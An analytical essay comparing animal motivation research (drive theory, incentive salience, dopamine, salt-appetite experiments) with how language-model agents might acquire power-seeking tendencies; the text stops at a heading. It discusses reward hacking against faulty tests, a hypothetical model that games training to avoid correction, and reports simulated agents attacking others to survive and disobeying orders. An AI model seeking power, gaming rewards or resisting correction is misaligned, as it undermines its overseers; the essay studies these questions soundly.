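# What animal motivation theory can and cannot tell us about language-model agents

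## Language-model agents and the claim borrowed from animal psychology

A language-model agent is a trained language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that its output text causes actions such as searching the web, making a purchase or changing a file on a server. Animal motivation theory is the part of psychology that explains why animals pursue food, water, drugs and other rewards, and why they so often start when they meet a cue, such as a sound that has come before food in the past. Some writers on AI risk argue that a language-model agent might grab resources or access roughly as a trained animal goes for food, because something in the situation triggers a learned tendency, and that it might do so without an overall plan. Whether the animal theory supports this argument depends on how these agents are made and on how they would need to resemble animals for the argument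 to hold.

### From text prediction to an agent

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are numbers called weights, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a document (a news article, some code, a forum thread) and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. This lowers the sum of −log p(next token | tokens before it) over the whole collection of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which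 only continues text.

To continue a worked answer to 347 × 28 well, though, a model needs something like the procedure for long multiplication. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing text about people similarly requires a model of those people. In their example, a story partly written by a base model, Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, and David, who wants the same job, gives her a lukewarm reference. Writing that requires some model of what each of them wants and believes. So a language model has already learned a lot about how creatures with desires behave before it is trained with any reward.

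Developers can turn a base model into a crude assistant without further training by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, so that the most likely continuation is a helpful reply. Post-training is more thorough and changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples chosen to show the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, answers are scored using people's preferences, and the algorithm makes the kinds of answer that score higher more likely. Developers use post-training to shape the model's character as well as its skills. Anthropic says the aim of post-training Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, was an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a written "constitution".

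Reinforcement learning on tasks is the training stage that prompts the comparison with animals. The model attempts a task with a checkable result, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and other software scores the attempt to produce the reward. In the simplest version of the method, the algorithm changes the weights in proportion to (R − b) × ∇ log p(attempt), where R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward for similar attempts, and ∇ log p(attempt) is the direction in weight space that makes the attempt more probable. Attempts that score above the baseline therefore become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. The rule contains no term for why an attempt scored well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a forum post, describes a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a second model's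 rating. If some of the tests are wrong, an agent that also satisfies the wrong tests will outscore one that only writes correct code.

The weights of a large language model (LLM) normally stay fixed after training. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". In each pass through the loop, the model reads its context, which contains the instructions, the messages so far, and the results of earlier tool calls, and then outputs text. If the text contains a command, the surrounding software (the scaffolding) runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model reads again.

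A model's context is limited. Claude Opus 5 has a limit of a million tokens, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Recall gets worse well before the context is full, partly because the model must relate n² pairs of tokens in a text of n tokens. Engineers have several ways to work within these limits. The software can have the model summarise a long history and start again from the summary. The model can write notes to a file and read them later. A lead agent can also give parts of the job to subagents, each with a clean context, which return summaries that are often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can run loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand.

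Cues are unusually important for language-model agents because the model's output at each step depends on its fixed weights and the text in its context. Even a detail as small as a file path can matter. A file called test_utils.py suggests one purpose in a folder of tests and another among a program's core logic.

### The borrowed claim

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent has a consistent utility function if its choices in every situation fit the rule of picking the action with the highest expected number.

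The claim borrowed from animal psychology is that an agent can be dangerous without a consistent utility function. When an attempt at a task earns reward, training strengthens whatever inside the model produced it, mostly for similar situations. Over many tasks, the model develops contextually activated tendencies, which are learned dispositions that influence action only when the situation has certain features. Some successful attempts will have involved obtaining something useful, perhaps a password, more computing time or permission to write to a folder, so some of the tendencies will be tendencies to acquire such things. A cue in the context may activate one of these during a task where nobody wanted the acquisition. That would be power-seeking, which here means acquiring or keeping resources, access, influence or continued operation beyond what the task and its overseers allow. This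 doesn't require a consistent utility function, because a tendency triggered by a password need not fit with anything the same model does an hour later.

The part about learning comes from shard theory, an account of human values that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the research centre where Turner then worked, describes values as contextually activated influences on decisions, formed by reinforcement. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* extends the account to machines in a single sentence, saying that developers often train AI by reinforcement as well, so the same might apply.

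The claim about acquisition needs separate support. Reinforcement can leave a model with any tendency that helped it score, including harmless ones. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a "motivation" to put a closing bracket after an opening one. Whether training also instils a tendency to collect passwords depends on which tasks developers set and what they reward, so general facts about reinforcement cannot settle the question. The same post gives a reason to doubt that tendencies will stay narrow. Each time training moves to a new kind of task, a set of narrow habits does poorly, while a broader motive, such as seeking reward for its own sake, does well and gains strength. But if developers use only a handful of reward schemes, one narrow habit for each may be enough.

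The claim that power-seeking needs no consistent utility function is about what is possible. It is a good answer to anyone reassured by the incoherence of present models, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular model will seek power. For that, the argument relies on the comparison with animals.

### Behaviour, computation, mechanism

How much animal research can tell us about language-model agents depends on how the two are alike. A thermostat and a shivering dog both hold a temperature. If they share only that observable behaviour, the likeness supports predictions only about conditions like those already seen. For example, we can predict that each will produce more heat if the room cools a little.

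Suppose the thermostat and the dog also perform the same computation, in which each compares a measured temperature with a set point, the temperature it maintains, and produces heat when the measurement is lower. We can then predict the results of experiments nobody has tried. If a lamp heats the thermostat's sensor, the furnace stays off while the house gets cold. Warming the part of the dog's brain that senses temperature should stop the shivering while the rest of the dog cools. Raising the set point starts the heating in a room that was already warm enough, and a fever does roughly the same to the dog.

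A shared causal mechanism goes further, because the same kinds of parts and processes produce the behaviour. The dog shares its shivering mechanism with other dogs and, to a large extent, with people. This lets us also predict the effects of drugs and injuries, and how the behaviour develops. For example, a muscle relaxant that stops one dog shivering will stop another, but it will have no effect on a furnace.

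When shivering fails to warm a dog, it gets up and lies by the stove, whereas a thermostat with a broken furnace keeps signaling for heat. The two behave alike under ordinary conditions and even share a computation, but we could not have predicted from either similarity that the dog would go to the stove. The worry about language-model agents is similar, because it concerns what an agent will do when the permitted way to get a result is blocked and a forbidden one is available.

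An agent that uses a password as soon as it sees one behaves, in that respect, like a rat that runs to a lever when a light comes on. Their computations are similar only if something inside the model plays the role of incentive value, which is a cue's power to attract pursuit. In animals, that power depends on both past learning and the body's present state. Their mechanisms are similar only if the same kind of process creates the tendency in both. The borrowed claim requires at least some similarity in computation or mechanism, because it is largely a forecast about models that nobody has trained yet.

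### When an analogy supports a prediction

One of shard theory's authors argued in a forum reply that an analogy supports a prediction only if the same causal mechanism produces the outcome in both cases. The reply was about a different analogy, which predicts how intelligent machines are likely to behave from the dangerous ways intelligent humans behave. The author pointed out that one could also generalise from humans to predict systems that mostly care about other people and do not destroy the world. Without a reason to prefer one of these generalisations, the conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice between them.

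The reply's example of a sound analogy is an analog computer that simulates a spring. A simple electrical circuit shows why it works. A weight on a spring obeys m·x″ + c·x′ + k·x = 0, where x is the displacement, m the mass, c the friction and k the stiffness. The charge q in a circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor obeys L·q″ + R·q′ + q/C = 0. The equations have the same form, with 1/C in place of k, so a smaller capacitance speeds up the oscillation just as a stiffer spring does. But a spring can also snap from metal fatigue, which the circuit's equation cannot predict. The principle therefore requires a shared causal structure that extends as far as the outcome one wants to predict, but the two systems need not be built from the same parts. The shared structure the author proposed for shard theory is that brains and artificial networks both start out more or less random and learn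 by local adjustments, from prediction and from reward.

People can predict things well without knowing the mechanism. Farmers bred better cattle for centuries before anyone had heard of genes. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly treats talk of an AI's "motivations" as a description of its inputs and outputs that helps with prediction, without claiming that anything like a motivation exists inside it.

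The objection is right about a system that somebody has watched. If a model has taken the forbidden password in most of two hundred test runs, it will probably do so in the next similar run, and predicting this requires neither a theory of the model's internals nor a comparison with rats. The farmers, too, predicted the behaviour of cattle from watching cattle. An animal analogy is useful only when it helps predict something about a model that observing the model has not shown, and a match in behaviour is a poor guide to whether it will. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that quite different inner patterns, some aimed at reward itself and some at long-term power, can all favour the same behaviour in training but lead to different behaviour later. Suppose developers test a model by credibly offering it high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks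 reward accepts, while one that seeks lasting influence declines because accepting would prompt the developers to train the tendency away.

The behavioural selection model also includes a causal mechanism, though it doesn't specify what happens inside the network. It claims that during training, patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour gain influence over later behaviour. Developers know this part of the mechanism because they built it. That may be enough to apply some of what psychologists know about reinforcement to language-model agents, but it would not be enough to apply what they know about hunger.

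A more serious difficulty for the principle is that two things can be alike because one is a copy of the other. A portrait can show the colour of the sitter's hair without sharing any mechanism with the sitter. Marks and colleagues think much of the human-like behaviour of AI assistants arises because the model learned to imitate characters from text, and post-training then selected and refined one of them. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When given a reply that already began with a thought about a secret goal, Claude Opus 4 went on to confess to a plan to make paperclips. Rogue machines often have this goal in writing about AI, and the model's post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded it.

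The principle therefore needs to cover copying as well as shared mechanism, but this change gives the borrowed claim only limited support. Copying can give a model the greed of a character in a novel, and it supports predictions about whatever people have written down. It gives no reason to expect the things that animal experiments measure and stories leave out, such as how strongly a cue attracts an animal in different bodily states. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers, and they expect that far more post-training could give a model goals that belong to no character it has read about. As that happens, the case for an animal-like attraction to resources increasingly depends on reinforcement alone.

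How closely reinforcement in a language model resembles reinforcement in an animal depends on four things: whether the model has anything that functions like a bodily state, whether training reward corresponds to the brain's dopamine signals, when learning happens, and whether a single continuing individual both learns and acts.

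## Drive, incentive value and incentive salience in animals

A hungry rat will work for food that a full rat ignores, so bodily need affects motivation. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about how. The older view is that need pushes the animal into action. In the view that largely replaced it, need makes food and the cues that come before it more attractive, and this attraction moves the animal. Cues matter much more in the newer view, so it is the natural one to compare with a language-model agent that reacts to a password in its context.

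### Drive reduction and its critics

The American psychologist Clark Hull published the classic version of the older view in 1943. A deficit, such as a shortage of water, produces a drive, an unpleasant internal state that pushes the animal to act until the deficit is gone. Hull defined reward as the fall in drive. When a thirsty rat presses a lever and gets water, its thirst drops, and the drop strengthens the habit of pressing. The theory uses one quantity, drive, to explain why the rat starts, what it learns and why it stops. It dominated the psychology of motivation through the 1940s and 1950s.

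According to Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the most damaging evidence against Hull's drive theory came from experiments in the 1960s that stimulated rats' brains with electrodes, mostly in the lateral hypothalamus, a region that helps control eating. The rats worked eagerly to switch the current on. When the experimenters switched it on for them, the same electrodes often made the rats start eating, drinking, mating or looking after pups. Hull's theory rules out this combination, because a current that makes a rat eat must raise its drive, which should be punishing, while a rewarding current must lower its drive and so should interrupt a meal.

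A defender of Hull could reply that an electrode excites many neurons at once and might stimulate neighboring hunger and reward circuits. Feeding experiments avoid that problem. In some, rats could press a bar to send nutrients straight into their stomachs. They learned to press only when each infusion came with a taste of saccharin, and the taste alone was not enough either. Other experimenters did get rats to work for stomach feeding, but the rats earned only about 30% of their normal calories that way. Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where milk went into the stomach, and ran to a place where they could drink it. Dogs that received a full day's calories intravenously still chose to eat their customary meals and soon became obese.

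Cues for hunger are also weak. Rats typically don't eat more in a place where they have often been hungry. If drive pushes behaviour, the place should bring back some of the hunger and make them eat more. But if they have also eaten there while hungry, its cues can later start them eating even when they are full.

Berridge is a leading author of the rival theory, so his choice of evidence deserves some caution, but he does report cases where drive theories survive. Mice eat when experimenters stimulate hunger neurons in the hypothalamus that release a substance called AgRP. The mice later avoid a flavour that accompanied the stimulation, as if the hunger had been unpleasant. However, another laboratory found that mice will work to turn the same neurons on. Mice also drink when thirst neurons are active and will work to turn them off, as Hull would have expected. Berridge thinks gentler stimulation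 may one day separate the drinking from the unpleasantness, but until someone does this, the thirst result supports drive theory.

### Bodily state as an amplifier

The psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates developed the main alternative. In the 1970s Bindra proposed that a cue predicting a reward acquires some of the reward's power to attract. In the 1980s Toates added that this power depends on the body's current state, just as the pleasure of a drink depends on thirst. On this account, a bodily state acts mainly by raising the incentive value of particular things, so a hungry animal with no food in sight and no cue for food has little to pursue.

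This explains the bar-pressing rats fairly well, since an infusion into the stomach offers nothing to see, smell or taste. It explains the dogs less well. If hunger makes food attractive, a dog with a day's calories in its blood should find its dinner less attractive, but the dogs ate as usual. Perhaps intravenous calories don't make a dog feel full. In that case, the dogs' drive never fell, and the experiment is weaker evidence against Hull than it seems.

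Berridge uses "incentive salience" for both the cue-triggered part of this attraction and the brain process behind it. It differs from a considered desire, which rests on beliefs about what an action will bring. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (2015), a review of the brain circuits involved, gives three tests for whether a cue has incentive salience: the animal approaches the cue, it will work to obtain the cue alone, and the cue sets off a burst of effort to get the reward. Rats pass the approach test when they sniff and nibble a metal lever because its appearance has come before sugar.

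### Two models with numbers

Drive reduction has made a partial comeback in mathematical form. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define drive as the distance between the body's present state and its set point. For one variable, in the simplest case, drive is D(h) = |h* − h|, where h is the present level and h* the set point. An outcome that adds an amount k has the reward

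r = D(h) − D(h + k).

If the set point is 100 and a meal adds 30, then at level 60 the meal cuts drive from 40 to 10, so its value is +30. At level 95 the same meal overshoots the set point and raises drive from 5 to 25, so its value is −20.

In the simplest case, a rat at level 40 implausibly gets exactly as much from the meal as a rat at level 60. The general formula fixes this by raising each variable's distance to a power n, adding the results and taking the m-th root, where n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, drive for a single variable is the distance squared, and the meal is worth 1,500 at level 60 and 2,700 at level 40. The meal's value now also depends on other needs. If the rat at level 60 is also 40 units short of water, the meal is worth only about 660, because most of the rat's drive would remain after eating.

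Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point, provided it gives later rewards less weight. Without that discounting the proof fails, because each reward is the difference between two successive levels of drive, so the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal that nearly starved and then returned to its starting state would get the same total reward as one that never left that state.

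The model can also explain the stomach-feeding experiments. Digestion takes time, so the brain has to estimate k from taste and smell. Food delivered through a tube has no taste, so the estimate and the reward are both zero. For saccharin, the estimate is too high. An experiment with water supports this idea. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for a drink. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water by mouth to one group and into the stomach to another. Only the animals that could taste the water switched to the yellow key. Yet when experimenters split the water between the two routes, the animals stopped once they had received a certain total, whatever the split. So learning depended on taste, even though the body's actual state determined when the animals had had enough.

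The dogs don't fit this model either, since a calorie raises h whether it comes from a drip or a bowl. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for very tasty food that applies whatever the body needs. Such a bonus could keep the dogs eating, but it has nothing to do with drive reduction.

The incentive salience account has its own model, described in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009). The model starts with the value V that an animal has learned for a cue. When the animal meets the cue again, a number κ, representing the body's current state, changes that value. If the state is the same as during learning, κ is 1 and the cue keeps its learned value. An appetite raises κ above 1 and satiety lowers it. Each appetite has its own κ, so salt hunger raises the value of cues for salt but has little effect on cues for sugar.

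The model has two forms. In the multiplicative form, the cue's pull is κ × V, which suits ordinary changes in appetite but cannot turn repulsion into attraction. Suppose a cue for very salty water has a learned value of −1.3, as in Zhang and colleagues' simulation. With κ = 5, the product is −6.5, so a rat in need of salt would avoid the cue more strongly than before. In the additive form, the pull is V + ln κ. With κ = 5, this gives −1.3 + 1.61, or about +0.3. The cue becomes attractive once κ exceeds about 3.7.

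Multiplying learned values by a negative number changes their sign but also reverses the order of preference. If weak, medium and strong brine have learned values of −0.3, −0.8 and −1.3, multiplying by −1 makes the strongest brine the best of the three. Adding a constant keeps the weakest brine the best, which according to Zhang and colleagues is closer to what animals do when a whole family of tastes changes sign.

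Both forms differ from learning by prediction error, the standard account of how a cue gets its value, in which the value moves a fraction of the way towards each new outcome. Suppose the fraction is a tenth, and salt that was worth −1.3 to a rat is worth +1.3 once the rat is salt-starved. After one taste, the cue's value has risen only to −1.04, and it takes seven tastes to get above zero. In the κ model, the value changes before the rat tastes the salt again.

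### The salt lever

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports the experiment that bears most directly on this difference. Robinson and Berridge used salt because laboratory rats get plenty of it in their food and so have never been short of it. A salt appetite is therefore a new state for the rats, and they have had no chance to learn anything while in it.

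Twelve rats each had a thin tube leading into the mouth. Whenever a particular metal lever slid out of the wall with its own sound, the tube then delivered a squirt of brine about as salty as the Dead Sea, whatever the rat did. A different lever on the opposite wall signaled sugar water, and nothing followed a third. The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some stayed pressed against the far wall.

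After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats overnight with two drugs that make the body lose sodium and mimic the hormonal signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it, gripped it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they went on ignoring the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them excitable.

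The rats got the brine itself only afterwards. They now reacted to it mostly with pleasure, at 40 times the rate of any previous day. Five days later, with their sodium back to normal, the salt lever had lost much of its attraction. This loss is hard to explain by learning from outcomes. The rats' most recent experience of the lever had been repeated pairings with brine they enjoyed, so stored value should have kept it attractive.

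The result is strong evidence against any theory in which a cue's attractiveness depends only on how good its consequences have been. It is weaker evidence for the κ model in particular. Zhang and colleagues picked their values of κ for illustration, and nobody measured κ separately from the behaviour it explains, so the additive form allows a reversal but doesn't predict how large a deficit should produce one. A version of Keramati and Gutkin's model also produces the reversal, if the lever reminds the rat of the taste of salt and the rat's brain values that taste by present need. With a set point of 100, a mouthful that adds 30 is worth −30 to a rat at 100 and +30 to a rat at 60, with no relearning needed. Robinson and Berridge hold that the lever must bring back a sensory memory of saltiness. They also note that the earlier training with the sugar lever may have helped the rats to treat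 a metal lever as attractive.

Deliberate choice doesn't seem to be as flexible as the response to a visible cue. In earlier experiments, rats that had learned actions that produced salt didn't use them in a new salt appetite until they had tasted salt in that state.

The claim about language-model agents that borrows from this research is that reward strengthens a tendency and a cue later sets it off. This explains at most part of how the rats responded to the salt lever. They had learned only bad things about it, but they approached it anyway because their bodies had changed.

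### "Wanting" without "liking"

In the salt experiment, wanting and enjoying changed together. More than 80% of the rats made pleasure reactions to the lever before any brine arrived. Until the late 1980s, Berridge and his colleagues believed that wanting and enjoying always go together, and that the brain chemical dopamine produces the pleasure.

Berridge and Robinson measured pleasure by facial reactions to taste. Human babies lick their lips at sugar, and gape and shake their heads at bitter things, and rats react similarly. Drugs that disrupted dopamine left rats' reactions to sugar intact, as did destroying nearly all their dopamine, although those rats no longer made any effort to eat. Stimulating the dopamine system with an electrode made rats eat intensely without any sign that they enjoyed the food more. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson concluded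 that dopamine makes animals want rewards but produces neither the pleasure nor the learning. They call the two processes "wanting" and "liking", with quotation marks partly because either can occur without a conscious feeling.

A rat's tongue movements are an indirect measure of pleasure and work only for tastes, so the human evidence is important. People who take drugs that block dopamine receptors say they want less food, cocaine and heroin, but rate them as no less pleasant. A medicine that raises dopamine doesn't make ordinary people report more pleasure. "Liking" seems to depend on much smaller patches of brain tissue, each about a cubic millimetre in a rat. Opioids in these patches can double or triple the pleasure reactions, but dopamine does not.

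If dopamine increases the motivation that cues trigger, extra dopamine should increase effort when a cue is present and do little otherwise. Peciña, Schulkin and Berridge (2006), in *Nucleus accumbens corticotropin-releasing factor increases cue-triggered motivation for sucrose reward*, tested this with a procedure that separates the cue's effect from other reasons a rat might work. Rats first learned to press one of two levers for sugar pellets. In separate sessions, they learned that a 30-second sound came before free pellets. In the test, the rats had the levers and heard the sound together for the first time. Pressing produced no pellets, and the sound played every few minutes regardless of what the rats did, so nothing in the test could reinforce pressing.

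Without a drug, the sound raised pressing by about half. Amphetamine, which releases dopamine, tripled these bursts of pressing when injected into the nucleus accumbens, one of the main targets of dopamine neurons. The drugged rats pressed no more than usual between sounds or during a different sound that had never come before sugar, and they mostly ignored the other lever. The bursts usually faded within a minute of the sound's end, although the drug was still in the brain. Amphetamine in the same region does not strengthen rats' pleasure reactions to a bittersweet drink, so the rats were probably not pressing more because they expected to enjoy the sugar more.

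Under amphetamine the rats went to the sugar dish less often during the sound, although a cue with greater pull might have been expected to send them there more. Peciña and colleagues suggest that the rats were too busy pressing, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The stress hormone corticotropin-releasing factor had much the same effects as amphetamine at the higher of two doses. This may partly explain why people under stress binge or relapse when they run into a reminder.

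Addiction is the best-known application. Berridge and Terry Robinson's theory of incentive sensitization starts from the finding that repeated binges on addictive drugs can leave the dopamine system over-reactive in susceptible people. The change grows over weeks of abstinence and can last for years, long after withdrawal symptoms end. A drug cue then triggers intense "wanting" even in someone who no longer enjoys the drug much and has sincerely decided to stop. Similarly, 15% or more of Parkinson's patients who take medicines that act directly on dopamine receptors develop compulsive gambling, shopping, sexual behaviour or similar habits, especially at high doses. These compulsions usually recede when the dose is reduced.

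Zhang and colleagues describe a test of the theory in which one cue led to a second, which led directly to sugar. In their model, κ acts only on the reward that immediately follows a cue. If the sugar is worth 10 and each step back in time reduces its value by a tenth, the first cue starts with a value of 9 and the second with 10. A drug state of κ = 3 leaves the first at 9 and raises the second to 30. Recordings from the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, followed this pattern. Amphetamine, a history of amphetamine binges, or both together raised neurons' firing mainly to the second cue. If the neurons had been signalling prediction error, their response should have been largest at the first cue, because the second added no new information about whether sugar was coming.

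### What dopamine does

Many neuroscientists think dopamine does carry a prediction error. In its usual form, the error is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward just received, V is the reward the animal expects from a situation onward, and γ discounts the future. Dopamine neurons in an untrained animal fire when food arrives unexpectedly. After training they fire at the cue and are quiet when the food comes, as the formula requires. On this view dopamine is a teaching signal, and its main effect is on what the animal does next time. On Berridge's view it acts on what the animal does now.

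McClure, Daw and Montague tried to unify the accounts by equating a cue's incentive salience with its learned value V. The salt lever result is a problem for that proposal, because V could not have changed before the rats tasted the brine.

The ordinary prediction error also fails to explain dopamine responses to salt. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) draws on recordings by Cone and colleagues from animals that had learned that a cue predicted salt. When the animals were short of sodium during both training and testing, their dopamine responded to the cue, as the standard account predicts. When they had enough sodium during testing, it responded to neither the cue nor the salt. When they were short of sodium only during testing, it responded to the salt but not the cue. The ordinary formula gives the same answer in all these cases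 because it has no term for the state of the body.

To remedy this, van Swieten and Bogacz propose multiplying both the reward r and the expectation V by m, the gap between the desired and the present level of sodium. The error becomes δ = m × (r − V), and the learned value changes in proportion to m × δ, so need enters twice. With their settings of m = 2 for a depleted animal and m = 0.2 for one close to balance, the depleted animal learns a hundred times as fast from the same difference between r and V. The nearly balanced animal learns almost nothing about the cue, so the cue later triggers little dopamine response, even if the animal is depleted by then.

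That explanation is hard to reconcile with the salt lever results. Robinson and Berridge's rats also learned about their cue when their sodium levels were normal, and it attracted them the first time they saw it while sodium-depleted. Either the attraction doesn't need the burst of dopamine that Cone and colleagues looked for, or the animals learned different amounts from the two procedures. Robinson and Berridge did find signs of activity in the dopamine system of rats that encountered the lever while depleted, but their marker was a protein that builds up over many minutes, so it cannot reveal a brief response to a cue.

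More recent modelling favours a prediction-error account that includes bodily need. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) fitted a set-point model to rats' choices between salt solutions. Much like real rats, the simulated rats preferred sodium to potassium but showed no preference between sodium and lithium, which taste alike. The model's prediction errors rose with sodium deficit and fell with satiety, as measured dopamine does. They also argue that the model covers incentive salience, since bodily state changes the value of actions from moment to moment. If so, the disagreement between the two accounts is partly about terminology, though the model's good fit to dopamine levels doesn't establish what the dopamine causes.

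Blocking dopamine tests its role more directly, though no account fits the results perfectly. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that dopamine neurons responded to salt according to the animal's sodium balance. Yet a drug that blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite, although it did affect how much water the animals drank. Switching off the nucleus accumbens altogether reduced the motivation for salt. So the region matters for this appetite, but the dopamine that reaches it may not, at least once the appetite is under way. This is a problem for incentive salience theory's claim about dopamine, because the most dramatic evidence for cue-triggered "wanting" comes from salt.

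Another possibility is that dopamine makes effort easier. Around 1990 the neuroscientist John Salamone pointed out that moderate suppression of dopamine often makes animals work less for food without making them eat less of it. Incentive salience can also explain this, since animals should work less for food that attracts them less. The two accounts differ on what extra dopamine does when no cue is present. If dopamine only made effort easier, amphetamine should have raised pressing throughout the test, but Peciña and colleagues found the increase only around the sugar cue.

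Another proposal is that dopamine sets the learning rate, which is the fraction of each error that goes into changing the stored value. Extra dopamine would speed up whatever the animal was learning, including that a cue no longer leads to food. If dopamine were the error itself, extra dopamine should make that cue seem better than it is. These two roles are hard to distinguish in the model of van Swieten and Bogacz, because need increases both the error and the response to it.

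Dopamine may well do several of these jobs. Its slow background level was long thought to energise behaviour and its brief bursts to drive learning, but van Swieten and Bogacz point to recent experiments that make this division less clear. Their model needs both signals and assumes that the receiving neurons can tell them apart, though how neurons might do so is an open question.

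## Bodily need and what stands in for it in a language model

All of these theories start from a body that uses up what it needs to survive. A rat loses water with every breath. Its body works to keep its water near a certain level, and the rat dies if the level stays too low. In the newer theories, the shortage also makes water and its cues more attractive before the rat has learned or worked out anything. A bodily need therefore supplies a variable that changes by itself, a set point, harm to the organism when the variable misses the set point, and an automatic effect on the value of cues.

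A language-model agent has little that resembles bodily need. Its weights are fixed and its context is stored text, so an agent left unused for a month does not change. The context fills up as the agent works, but it has an upper limit rather than a set point, because unused space does no harm. Reaching the limit doesn't damage the model. Either the software summarises the history and the agent continues, or the run ends and the user loses some work.

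As the context fills, the agent's recall does automatically get worse. This is closer to tiredness than to hunger, because it makes the agent worse at many things without making extra room in the context more attractive. A shortage of money or computing time can make a password more attractive only if information about the shortage enters the network's computation, and in an ordinary agent it can enter only through the context.

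Software can have needs if someone builds them in. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes navigating agents whose low energy directly changes how they learn and choose. *[Social] Allostasis* (2025) simulates animals that have to keep their energy and social contact within a viable range. In both, the need is a term in the equations that select an action. Language models have no such term, but a need described in the prompt, a state represented inside the network, or a real counter kept by the surrounding software might influence their actions in some of the same ways.

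### A need written into the prompt

The simplest way to give a model a need is to tell it that it has one. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into a text version of Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures foraging on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gains 50 when it lands on a food source. It receives its current energy level at every step. Masumori and Ikegami never told the agents to survive, but they did tell them that they would die if their energy dropped below zero, and that they could "attack and kill" other agents to take their energy.

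In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. One attacker sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave away some of its own energy in 83.3% of trials.

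When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. They suggest that GPT-4o's earlier aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct rather than game-playing, but the result seems to be evidence against such an instinct. The added sentence didn't change the agent's energy, the food supply or what happens when energy reaches zero, and a starving rat would stay hungry however its situation was described. If a few words about the genre can stop the attacks, the behaviour probably depends on the kind of story the model infers from the prompt.

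The samples are also small. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, so GPT-4o would have gone from five attacks to one. If the added sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large would still turn up about 8% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, which doesn't fit Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive.

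Another of their experiments tested whether agents would follow an order that put their survival at risk. The prompt told the agent to fetch a treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, every model except GPT-4o-mini always complied. When the path crossed poison, and the prompt warned that stepping on it meant dying soon, compliance fell to 33.3% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It stayed at 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those three models advanced only 6.7 squares on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path, presumably because the poison killed them on the way. If so, the agents that turned back didn't lose a chance at the treasure, because they would have died before reaching it. An agent that cared only about its task would have had the same reason to stay alive.

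Some designers write the urge into the prompt along with the need. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), software tracks levels of simulated hormones for each agent. When "cortisol" passes a threshold, the software adds a description of guilt to the prompt, along with the words "I have an impulse to rectify my mistake." An agent that then makes amends is more or less following the prompt, whereas a rat's impulse to eat has to come from the bodily shortage itself.

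### A state inside the network

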